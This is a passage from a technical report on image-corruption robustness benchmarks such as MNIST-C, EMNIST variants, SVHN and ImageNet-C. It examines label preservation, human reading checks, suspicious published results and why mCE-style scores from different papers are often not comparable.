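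Polarity does affect how much of the image changes. Brightness alters 83% of the pixels in the white-on-black letter and only 17% in the black-on-white one. Brightening the background gives a network trained on black backgrounds a very unfamiliar input, which is consistent with the collapses under brightness in MNIST-C. Shot noise leaves black pixels unchanged, so on EMNIST it roughens only the strokes, whereas on black-on-white letters it would cover the background. Snow can't lighten a white background, so on black-on-white letters it would show only on the strokes.

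Researchers who invert EMNIST images to look like ordinary writing should therefore say whether they did so before or after applying the corruption. The order changes the test set for brightness, shot noise and snow, but not for contrast.

### When the label changes

A corruption can meet Mu and Gilmer's criterion of label preservation for some classes but not others, and averages over all classes can hide failures on a few pairs of classes.

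Rotating a 6 by 180 degrees makes it a 9, so a function that draws angles from the full circle can make labels wrong. A rotation of 20 or 30 degrees is safe for most people's handwriting. Letters can change at smaller angles than digits, because a quarter turn makes an N into a Z. A half turn swaps M with W and lower-case d with p, and a horizontal flip turns b into d.

**3 and 8.** Blur closes the openings of some 3s, making them look like 8s, but it rarely makes an 8 look like a 3. Under level 5 defocus blur, a one-pixel opening keeps only a third of its contrast. On a faint SVHN digit, that leaves a contrast of 8 grey levels, which is hard to see on an ordinary screen.

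EMNIST's splits differ in which characters they separate. By_Class has 62 classes, one for each digit, capital and small letter. Balanced has 47, because it merges the two cases of 15 letters whose capital and small forms look alike, including C, O and S. It still separates the digit 0 from the letter O, and 1 from both I and L, although these can look alike too. Letters has no digits and merges the capital and small forms of every letter.

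In By_Class, some of these distinctions are nearly gone before any corruption is applied. A capital O and a small o differ mainly in size, and Cohen and colleagues' conversion scales every character to fill the frame. Errors on such a pair are therefore little evidence of the corruption's effect.

Even Letters has a pair of this kind, because a capital I and a small l can both be written as a single vertical stroke. In *Confusion-Adaptive Margin Learning for Handwritten Letter Recognition*, Nouri (2026) trained a network that got 95.63% of the clean test letters right. Of its 908 errors, 344 were between I and L, and another 137 were between G and Q. Those two pairs account for 53% of the errors (this report's calculation).

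Anyone reporting EMNIST results also has to name the split and give its size. Cohen and colleagues describe Letters as having 26 classes in their text, but their table lists 37 classes and 14,800 test images. Nouri used 26 classes and 20,800 test images. Random guessing scores 3.8% with 26 balanced classes and 2.1% with the 47 classes in the Balanced split.

### A check with human readers

Looking through a page of samples, as Mu and Gilmer did, catches gross failures. A small reading test measures how readable the images are. Two or three people label a mix of clean and corrupted images without time pressure, choosing from the full list of classes or answering "can't tell". For SVHN, they have to label the middle digit.

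Readers need to label clean images too, because some letters, such as I and L, are hard to tell apart even without corruption. If readers agree with only 80% of the labels on clean images of those letters, 78% on blurred ones is a good result, but it would look like a failure without the clean figure. No reader should see both the clean and corrupted versions of the same image, since remembering the first would help them label the second.

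If no label changes among 60 randomly chosen images of one corruption type and level, the true rate of changed labels is below 5% with 95% confidence (this report's calculation). The hard pairs need their own samples, because 60 random SVHN images would include only about seven 3s. Testing all 75 combinations of type and level this way would take 4,500 answers per reader. Testing only level 5 would take 900, or 45 minutes at three seconds each. If level 5 passes, the milder levels normally pass too, except for elastic transformation, whose overall stretching is largest at level 1.

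The same test can set the levels in a pilot, before anyone touches the test images:

1. Take a few hundred training images, including plenty of faint ones and hard pairs.
2. Apply each corruption type at about eight strengths, from barely visible to unreadable.
3. Find the greatest strength at which readers still match at least 95% of their clean accuracy, and make it level 5.
4. Place the other four levels below it.
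5. Run two unrelated networks trained on clean images. If neither loses any accuracy at level 5, the type adds little. If both drop to guessing on images that people read easily, look for a fault in the code first.
6. Fix the constants before testing any new method.

The 95% threshold is a judgement, and a stricter one would give a milder benchmark. Some corruption types may not have five useful levels that meet the threshold. In that case, using fewer levels is better than including unreadable images. *SwordBench* set a precedent by dropping level 5 of ImageNet-C.

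For SVHN, one constant per level may never suit both faint and clear digits. Scaling the noise to each photograph's contrast would make the damage more even but less realistic, because a camera's noise doesn't adapt to how clearly a house number stands out from its background. Keeping the constants fixed and reporting results for faint and clear digits separately preserves the realism and still shows where the errors come from.

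### Existing custom variants

Researchers who have made corrupted versions of these or similar datasets chose very different designs.

EMNIST-DA is probably the closest thing to a public corrupted EMNIST. Eastwood, Mason and colleagues released it with *Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration* (2021), which studies how a network can adapt to a new camera or scanner using only unlabelled images from it. In *Navigating Noise* (2023), Ferianc, Bohdal and colleagues corrupted the SVHN test set to compare ways of adding randomness during training. Fashion-MNIST-C comes from Michael Weiss and Paolo Tonella's *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*. The fragile EMNIST results mentioned at the start of this report come from Arpan Kusari's *Encoding Robust Topological Signatures for Hyperdimensional Computing*.

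| Custom variant | Corruptions | Strengths |
|---|---|---|
| EMNIST-DA | 13 shifts | Chosen to give a range of starting accuracies |
| Ferianc and colleagues' SVHN | The 15 main and 4 extra types | Five levels |
| Fashion-MNIST-C | 11 types of noise, blur and transformation, plus flips and turns | Mostly random for each image |
| Nouri's EMNIST letters | Rotation | 5°, 10° |
| | Translation | 1, 2 pixels |
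| | Gaussian noise | 0.05, 0.10 |
| | Gaussian blur | 0.6, 1.0 pixels |
| | Thicker strokes, thinner strokes | One step each |
| Kusari's EMNIST letters | Rotation | 20° |
| | Gaussian noise | 0.1 |
| | Salt-and-pepper noise | 10% |
| | Cut-out squares | 4, 8, 12 pixels |
| | Shrinking | to 75%, 50% |

EMNIST-DA and Fashion-MNIST-C have released files. Ferianc and colleagues and Kusari publish code, from which others can generate images.

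**EMNIST-DA.** Eastwood and colleagues define a measurement shift as one that a network can recover from by extracting the same features as before, without learning new ones. This is close to label preservation, because the image must still contain the evidence for its class. Choosing the shifts by a network's initial accuracy on them suits the study of adaptation, which needs both mild and severe failures. It also ties the dataset to that network, as tuning does for MNIST-C.

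For SVHN, Ferianc and colleagues averaged over all 19 corruption types, so their score includes the four that Hendrycks and Dietterich reserved for validation. YAMLE contains the same 19 types and five corruptions for tables of numbers that match the ones Ferianc and colleagues describe, which suggests shared code. If so, their corrupted SVHN also uses YAMLE's own versions of motion blur and glass blur.

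They ranked the training methods on clean and on corrupted SVHN and compared the two orders with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings. Tau was 0.912 for error rate and 1.000 for calibration, a measure of how well a network's confidence matches its accuracy. Testing on corrupted images therefore barely changed the rankings. The methods may really rank almost the same way on both, but averaging over 95 combinations can also hide differences on individual corruption types. The main SVHN experiments used a plain fully connected network, so the result may not apply to convolutional ones.

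**Fashion-MNIST-C.** Weiss and Tonella wanted to test methods that sort unlabelled images so that the ones a network gets wrong come first. Earlier work had used adversarial examples as the mistakes, which they considered unfair because an adversarial attack changes a network's output scores as little as necessary, and some of the sorting methods use those scores. Corrupted images don't have this bias. Corrupting each image at a random strength suits their purpose because it mixes easy and hard cases. It is less useful for measuring robustness, since one overall score can't show how accuracy falls as damage increases.

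*Fashion-Mnist-C (Corrupted Fashion-Mnist)*, the dataset's page on Hugging Face, describes its repository as essentially a clone of MNIST-C's, but Weiss and Tonella did change which corruptions to include. They added flips, which are sound for clothing because a shoe pointing right is still a shoe, but would be wrong for letters. They also list saturation, although the images are grey, so it is worth checking whether the saturated images differ from the clean ones.

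**Nouri's ten conditions** are mild, plausible for handwriting (stroke thickness, for example, varies between real pens) and easy to reproduce from the stated constants. But they barely reduce the network's accuracy, which is 95.63% on clean letters and between 94.84% and 95.58% on the corrupted ones. The difference is 11 to 166 extra errors out of 20,800 (this report's calculation).

The training explains much of this. Nouri altered 70% of the training images with the same six kinds of corruption, and chose the final version of the network by its average accuracy on clean images and those six. This is a reasonable way to train a network to read letters well, but it means that the suite measures performance on corruptions the network has already seen, and it leaves almost no room for one method to beat another. The largest difference between Nouri's two training methods was 0.14 points, and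 none of the ten differences was statistically significant. A pilot with stronger corruption settings would have shown whether the suite could distinguish the two methods.

xAILab Bamberg's MedMNIST-C takes the idea of adapting the types further, with separate corruptions for nine kinds of medical imaging. The equivalent for EMNIST would be to damage the 128-pixel scans and then run Cohen and colleagues' conversion. A stray speck of dirt could then do something that no function on finished images reproduces. If the code that cuts out the character included the speck, the letter itself would come out smaller and off-centre.

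### Results that call for a check

Kusari's paper compares an ordinary convolutional network with hyperdimensional computing, which turns each image into a very long list of +1s and −1s and compares it with one stored list per class. The version of hyperdimensional computing it proposes uses shape features such as the number of holes in a letter. The table shows accuracies in per cent, with the shape-based figures taken after the final stage of training.

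| Test images | MNIST: network | MNIST: shape-based | EMNIST letters: network | EMNIST letters: shape-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.1 | 97.68 | 93.21 | 89.37 |
| Rotation, 20° | 99.16 | 97.61 | 93.21 | 89.25 |
| Gaussian noise, 0.1 | 11.35 | 88.79 | 3.84 | 50.80 |
| Shrunk to 75% | 94.36 | 92.29 | 3.85 | 5.12 |

Three of these results are surprising enough to need checking, though none of them proves a fault.

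Under noise, the network does no better than guessing on either dataset, so it has probably stopped distinguishing between classes altogether. Always answering "1" would score 11.35% on MNIST, because 1,135 of its 10,000 test digits are ones. Always answering the same letter would score 3.85% on the letter dataset, which has 800 test images per letter.

A person could easily read these images, because the difference between the white strokes and the black background is ten times the noise's standard deviation. Nouri's network scored 95.33% at the same noise setting, but it had trained with noise, so the comparison isn't fair. The shape-based method's 50.80% is more informative because, if both methods received the same images, it shows that the letters were still recognisable. In that case, either the network is very fragile or there was a mistake in preparing its input, such as a rescaling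 step that turns the black background grey. Fragility is possible, since one of the ordinary digit networks described earlier scored only 34% on the brightness corruption.

**Rotation.** The network's accuracy on letters is the same to two decimal places with and without a 20-degree rotation, so the number of correct answers among 20,800 images changed by at most one. For the shape-based method, which Kusari designed to be unaffected by rotation, the number changed by about 25. Nouri's network classified 23 fewer images correctly after a 5-degree rotation, even though it had trained on rotated letters (this report's calculations). Gains and losses could have cancelled out by chance, but that is very unlikely.

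The rotation code evidently alters the images, because the accuracy of a basic hyperdimensional classifier in the same paper drops from 95.50% to 18.30% on rotated MNIST digits. Perhaps the network received the unrotated images, or a preprocessing step straightened them first.

Letters shrunk to three quarters of their size are still easy to read, and both methods score above 92% on MNIST digits shrunk by that much. On EMNIST, both score close to chance, even though the shape-based method uses features that should barely depend on size. When two such different methods both fail on one dataset but not the other, the images are the first thing to inspect.

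A few short tests would settle most of this:

- Save ten images exactly as the network receives them, and print their lowest, average and highest values.
- Count how often the network predicts each class. A single class for every image points to a collapse, and the score then equals that class's share of the test set. On SVHN this can look like partial success, because always answering "1" scores 19.6%.
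- Set the noise to 0 and confirm that the clean accuracy comes back, then raise it in small steps. A sudden drop at the smallest step suggests a scaling fault.
- Rotate the letters by 90 degrees. If accuracy still doesn't change, the rotated images aren't reaching the network.

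## Why scores from different papers often cannot be compared

Two papers can report scores that aren't comparable even when their images and code are correct. The papers may combine the error rates differently, leave out some corruption types or severity levels, or divide by a different baseline, and they often still use the same names for the score and the dataset.

### Three ways to average the same errors

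Let $E^f_{s,c}$ be the error rate of model $f$ on corruption type $c$ at severity level $s$, and $E^f_{\text{clean}}$ its error rate on the clean test set. The simplest score is the unnormalised mean error, a plain average over 15 types and five levels:

$$\bar{E}^f = \frac{1}{75}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}.$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) first divides the model's errors on each type by AlexNet's, then averages the 15 ratios:

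$$\text{CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}, \qquad \text{mCE}^f = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15} \text{CE}^f_c.$$

Relative mCE does the same with the rise in error over clean images:

$$\text{relative CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s} \big(E^f_{s,c} - E^f_{\text{clean}}\big)}{\sum_{s} \big(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\big)}.$$

Papers usually multiply both ratios by 100, so AlexNet scores 100 on each. Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced the relative version because a model can lose little accuracy when images are corrupted and still have a poor mCE, because it makes many errors on clean images.

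"Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations" prints the formula for relative corruption error without the inner brackets, so a reader could subtract the clean error once from the sum of five errors instead of once per severity level. ResNet-50's published relative score on JPEG compression shows that the subtraction was done at every level, because the score is 132 and a single subtraction would give 81 (this report's calculation).

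The table compares four of their networks. The unnormalised errors are this report's calculation from the published scores for each type.

| Network | Clean error (%) | Unnormalised mean error (%) | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 78.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0 | 73.8 | 93.5 | 123.3 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 66.9 | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 61.0 | 76.7 | 105.0 |

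ResNet-50 has a much lower mCE than AlexNet (76.7 versus 100) but a higher relative mCE (105.0 versus 100), and lower is better on both. ResNet-50 classifies many more corrupted images correctly, but its error rises by 37.1 points from clean to corrupted images, while AlexNet's rises by 35.4. The two ResNets also rank in opposite orders on the two metrics.

Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded from results like these that corruption robustness in itself had barely changed between AlexNet and ResNet. ResNet-50 ranks below AlexNet only because of its relative scores on two corruption types, 146 on elastic transformation and 132 on JPEG compression. Its average over the other 13 types is 99.8 (this report's calculation).

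These types weigh so heavily because AlexNet's error rises little on them, so the denominator is small. The rise is 13 points under brightness and 48.8 under impulse noise. One extra point of error adds 7.7 to a model's relative score on brightness and 2.0 on impulse noise. With ordinary mCE, the same point adds 1.8 on brightness and 1.1 on impulse noise, and in the unnormalised mean it counts equally for every corruption type (this report's calculations).

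The unnormalised mean and mCE can also rank two models differently. Suppose one model has errors of 30% on brightness and 92% on impulse noise, and another has 36% and 85%. Over these two types, the second model has the lower unnormalised mean (60.5% against 61%), but the first has the lower mCE (76.4 against 77.9) because mCE gives brightness more weight.

### One name for two scores

*VITA* uses the name mCE for both the unnormalised mean error on the CIFAR benchmarks and the AlexNet-normalised score on ImageNet-C, and gives the formula for each. Hendrycks and Dietterich allow this. They write that any baseline will do, even one that is always wrong, and dividing by that baseline's 100% error leaves the score unchanged.

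Scores called "mCE" can be misread when they are quoted without their formulas. *VITA* reports an "mCE" of 26.9 for an ordinary WideResNet on CIFAR-10-C, meaning that the network misclassifies 26.9% of the corrupted images. ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7 on ImageNet-C is not an error rate, and a reader who took it for one would put the network's accuracy on corrupted images at 23%, when it is about 39%.

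AlexNet's published average errors also apply only to ImageNet-C's released files at all five severity levels. Dividing a model's errors at level 5 alone by these averages makes the model look worse than it is, because AlexNet would also have made more errors at level 5. Dividing errors on regenerated images by them compares results from different pixels.

### The MNIST-C average

The mean accuracy of 91.21% that Mu and Gilmer report for their ordinary network includes the clean digits. This report's recalculation shows that the means for their other five networks do too. A, B and C are the same adversarially trained networks as before.

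| Network | Published mean, with clean digits (%) | Mean of the 15 corruptions (%) | Published relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.21 | 90.68 | 100.0 |
| Adversarial A | 80.06 | 78.84 | 449.1 |
| Adversarial B | 78.86 | 77.55 | 579.1 |
| Adversarial C | 81.14 | 79.95 | 497.2 |
| Capsule | 77.60 | 76.14 | 530.8 |
| ABS | 82.46 | 81.36 | 233.9 |

Including the clean row in the average raises the weaker networks' scores most, by 1.5 points for the capsule network and 0.5 for the ordinary one. The ranking stays the same, so Mu and Gilmer's argument is unaffected. But if a later network scored 91.0% averaged over the corruptions alone, it would look worse than theirs despite being slightly better.

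Relative mCE in the same paper does leave out the clean row, and it ranks some networks differently. Network C has a higher mean accuracy than network A but a worse relative mCE because of brightness. The baseline, the ordinary network, loses only 1.9 points on brightened digits, while network A loses 53.8 (28 times as much) and network C loses 67.9 (36 times). Brightness accounts for nearly half of network C's relative mCE. Without it, the two networks would score almost the same, 279 for A and 277 for C (this report's calculations).

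### Two datasets called MNIST-C

Zhang also reports relative mCE on "MNIST-C", but this is the separate dataset mentioned earlier, which applies ImageNet-C's corruption types to MNIST at five severity levels. It shares only six corruption types with Mu and Gilmer's single-severity dataset, which Zhang doesn't cite. It also lacks translation and Canny edges, which together caused more than half of the ordinary network's added errors on Mu and Gilmer's dataset.

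Zhang describes the severity scaling as the benchmark's standard one. Readers still can't tell from this how strong the corruptions were, because the standard constants depend on image size and no set is meant for 28×28-pixel digits.

The baselines differ too. Zhang's denominator comes from an AlexNet that learned its filters on ImageNet and was then adapted to digits. The relative mCEs of 34.1 in Zhang's paper, 449.1 in Mu and Gilmer's and 105.0 on ImageNet-C therefore have different denominators and were measured on different images.

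### A good relative score from a weak classifier

The 34.1 is the result for RECAP, Zhang's method, which feeds each digit into a fixed random network and compares the response with a stored prototype for each class. The table compares RECAP with some of the alternatives.

| Model | Clean error (%) | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.9 | 99.9 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 1.9 | 52.1 |
| Same random network, ordinary linear output | 6.3 | 55.0 |
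| RECAP | 11.7 | 34.1 |

The model with the best relative score has the worst clean error. Relative mCE doesn't penalise this, because it subtracts clean error from corrupted error. In the extreme case, a classifier that predicts "1" for every image misclassifies 88.65% of clean MNIST digits and exactly as many corrupted ones. Its error doesn't rise under corruption, so its relative mCE is 0.

RECAP is far better than that, and it also scores lower than the linear output on the same random network, which suggests that its way of reading the network helps. But a model with a lower relative mCE can still make more mistakes on corrupted digits. On glass blur, RECAP's relative score is 56 and the perceptron's is 57, so their errors rise by almost the same amount. RECAP's error on clean digits is 9.8 points higher, so it makes more mistakes on the blurred ones too. The perceptron must make fewer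 errors than RECAP on at least seven of the 15 corruption types, whatever AlexNet's errors were (this report's calculation). Zhang presents the method as a trade of clean accuracy for robustness.

Mean error has the opposite bias, since a model can lower it just by becoming more accurate on clean images. Readers can tell which of the two effects they are seeing if a paper reports clean error beside either score.

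### Which types and which levels

Papers that use the same metric can still rank two models in opposite orders if they test different severity levels. The example below uses invented error rates, in per cent, for two models on one corruption type.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Mean of levels 1–5 | Mean of levels 1–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 12 | 15 | 25 | 60 | 24.4 | 15.5 |
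| Y | 18 | 20 | 24 | 30 | 45 | 27.4 | 23.0 |

Model X wins on the average of all five levels, and by more if the paper drops level 5. A paper that tests only level 5 would report that Y wins by 15 points. All three results are correct, but they give level 5 different weights. The full average gives it one fifth, and Y would win if that weight exceeded one third. Y could also win on relative error, which is the rise in error from clean to corrupted images. If clean error were 8% for X and 17% for Y, the average rise would be 16.4 points for X and 10.4 for Y.

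Recent papers make opposite choices about severity. Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, use only level 5 of CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C. *SwordBench*, from May 2026, drops level 5 of ImageNet-C as too destructive. It also uses 19 corruption types and ten classes, while Nam and colleagues use 15 types and all 1,000 classes. Both papers test on ImageNet-C, but they have no corrupted images in common.

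Each choice suits its purpose. Nam and colleagues study networks that adapt to bad conditions, and a mild corruption would leave them little to adapt to. *SwordBench* examines whether a researcher can remove the effect of a corruption from a network's internal representation, which makes little sense if the corruption has already hidden the object. But neither result measures a model's general robustness on ImageNet-C.

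Including the four validation types in the average usually changes the score less. AlexNet's unnormalised error is 78.9% over the 15 main types and 78.1% over all 19 (this report's calculation). The difference can be larger if developers trained or tuned the model on the validation types, as the protocol permits, because the 19-type average then includes corruptions used to develop it.

Leaving out corruption types can matter more, and some papers omit those whose functions are hard to install or slow to run. Lopes and colleagues left glass blur, motion blur and snow out of their uncompressed version. By this report's calculation, omitting those three would lower ResNet-50's mCE by about 1.2 points with no change to the network. One method on the ImageNet-C leaderboard improves on the ordinary ResNet-50 by only 1.4 points.

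Using regenerated files instead of the released ones can affect a score more than all of this. It changed the Gaussian noise score of Ford and colleagues' noise-trained network by 27 points, as described earlier.

### Networks that change during the test

Hendrycks and Dietterich's protocol evaluates a network that has finished training. Under test-time adaptation, the network's prediction for one image depends on the images before it, so the benchmark also has to specify their order.

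Nam and colleagues tested five adaptation methods both with a single corruption type for the whole test and with the type changing at irregular intervals. These are the accuracies in per cent for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100-C at level 5.

| Adaptation method | One type throughout | Changing types |
|---|---|---|
| SAR | 54.2 | 50.6 |
| TENT | 52.7 | 45.7 |
| SoTTA | 51.1 | 48.6 |
| RoTTA | 49.7 | 36.7 |
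| EATA | 33.1 | 43.7 |

RoTTA scores 16.6 points higher than EATA under the first arrangement and 7.0 points lower under the second, with the same network, corruption types and severity level. An adapted network's "accuracy on CIFAR-100-C" therefore means little unless the paper also describes the stream of images, and it shouldn't be listed in the same column as a fixed network's score.

Nam and colleagues' main interest is calibration, but they report accuracy in separate rows, which makes the comparison above possible.

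### An ordinary ResNet-50 is not one fixed thing

Hendrycks and Dietterich keep a leaderboard of ImageNet-C results with a ResNet-50 in the README of their code repository. The table shows some of its entries, with clean error in per cent.

| Method | mCE | Clean error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.7 | 23.85 |
| Group-wise Inhibition | 75.3 | 23.1 |
| Patch Uniform | 74.3 | 24.5 |
| AugMix | 65.3 | 22.47 |
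| Assemble-ResNet50 | 56.5 | 17.90 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 53.6 | 24.2 |

The gain from Patch Uniform, a method from Lopes and colleagues, depends on which ordinary ResNet-50 it is compared with. Its mCE is 2.4 points lower than that of the standard baseline in the README's table, but 6.3 points lower than that of Lopes and colleagues' own ResNet-50, which Hendrycks and Dietterich list below the table at 80.6. The README doesn't explain the 3.9-point gap between the two ordinary networks, but it probably comes from differences in training or image preparation. The gap is larger than the gain of either Group-wise Inhibition or Patch Uniform over the standard baseline.

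Preparing the images differently can have an effect of this size on its own. When Hendrycks and Dietterich passed the test images through a noise-removing filter, ResNet-50's mCE rose from 76.7 to 82.1. They think the filter also blurred fine detail in images that had no noise.

Leaderboard entries all use the same network design and training photographs, but they can differ in augmentation and other techniques. The leaderboard marks the last two entries as combinations of methods. Assemble-ResNet50 also has an error rate on clean images about 6 percentage points lower than ordinary training gives, so some of its lower mCE may come from better general accuracy. Augmentation that resembles the test corruptions, discussed earlier, can also make it unclear where a gain comes from.

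A model's improvement over a baseline that the same team trained in the same way is therefore more informative than its absolute score. Even these improvements aren't fully comparable across papers, because a weak baseline leaves more room for improvement.

### From small images to large ones

Researchers often develop a method on CIFAR-10-C, which is quick to run, and hope that it will work on larger photographs. In an early draft of the benchmark paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018) wrote that results on corrupted 32-pixel images did not predict corruption robustness on larger ones. They gave no figures, and the 2019 version, which introduced CIFAR-10-C, omits the sentence. They may have changed their minds, or they may only have lacked room for the evidence.

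Later results suggest that a method that greatly improves scores on one benchmark will often improve them on another, but not by the same amount. In *VITA*, AugMix reduces a WideResNet's mean error on CIFAR-10-C by 58%, from 26.9% to 11.2%. On the ImageNet-C leaderboard, it reduces a ResNet-50's mCE by 15% (this report's calculations). The gap is wide, although the two reductions are only roughly comparable because the networks and metrics differ.

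Small effects can change sign even between datasets with the same image size. The table shows mean errors (%) from *VITA* for ordinary and adversarial training.

| Network | CIFAR-10-C, ordinary | CIFAR-10-C, adversarial | CIFAR-100-C, ordinary | CIFAR-100-C, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllConvNet | 30.8 | 28.1 | 56.4 | 56.0 |
| DenseNet | 30.7 | 27.6 | 59.3 | 55.2 |
| WideResNet | 26.9 | 26.2 | 53.3 | 55.1 |
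| ResNeXt | 27.5 | 27.0 | 53.4 | 54.4 |

Adversarial training helped all four networks on CIFAR-10-C but hurt two of them on CIFAR-100-C, which uses the same corruption functions and differs only in its photographs and number of classes. On MNIST-C, adversarially trained networks did much worse than the ordinary one. A result on one corrupted dataset is a reason to test the method on another, but it is weak evidence of how the method will do there.

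### Random draws and training runs

A fixed network gets the same score every time it is tested on the same released files. Repeating the test does not measure how the score would change if the researchers retrained the network from a different random start.

When someone regenerates the images, the new random draws mainly affect individual results. As calculated earlier, a 20% error rate on one type at one level varies between draws with a standard deviation of at most 0.4 points. Most of this variation averages out over the benchmark. With independent draws for the nine random types at five levels, the mean over all 75 combinations would shift by less than 0.04 points (this report's calculation). A difference of half a point in the overall mean must therefore have another cause, such as the code or the training.

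Training variation doesn't average out in the same way, because one unlucky training run can affect every corruption's score. Suppose retraining a network changes its mean error with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If two teams each average three runs, the difference between their averages has a standard deviation of 0.41 points, so a gap of 0.8 points is weak evidence that either method is better.

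Nam and colleagues average three runs, but their main table doesn't show the spread. *SwordBench* gives the mean plus or minus two standard errors over five seeds in its ImageNet-C results. This is more informative, but with only five runs such a range contains the true mean about 88% of the time, not the 95% readers may expect (this report's calculation, assuming normally distributed results).

The number of distinct test images also limits precision. CIFAR-10-C's 750,000 main images are 75 versions of the same 10,000 photographs. A network that can't recognise one photograph will probably fail on many of its copies, so an error bar that treats the copies as independent will be too narrow. Nam and colleagues list only 1,000 samples for CIFAR-100-C, whose clean test set has 10,000 images. This may be a slip, but if they did use 1,000, the sampling error for one corruption type would be about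 1.6 points at 50% accuracy instead of 0.5.

### Comparisons that hold

Comparing models within one paper avoids most of these problems, provided that all the models are tested on identical files and trained on the same data with similar augmentation. Any peculiarities in the images are then the same for every model, as are the corruption types, severity levels and metric, although the result still depends on those choices.

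Testing models on identical files also makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose two models each misclassify about 20% of 10,000 images, and exactly one of them is right on 600 images. The first is right on 330 of those and the second on 270, so their accuracies differ by 0.6 percentage points. Because both were tested on the same images, only those 600 contribute to the difference, and its standard error is 0.24 points. If each model had been tested on a separate sample of 10,000 images, the standard error would be 0.57 points, and the same difference could easily be due to chance (this report's calculation).

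Scores from different papers can sometimes be compared if the papers publish enough detail to convert one score into the other. Hendrycks and Dietterich's scores for each corruption type, together with AlexNet's errors, give an unnormalised error of 61.0% for the ordinary ResNet-50. Rusak and colleagues later reported an accuracy of 39.2% on the same 15 types and five levels, which is an error of 60.8%. Rounding in the published scores could explain the 0.2-point difference.
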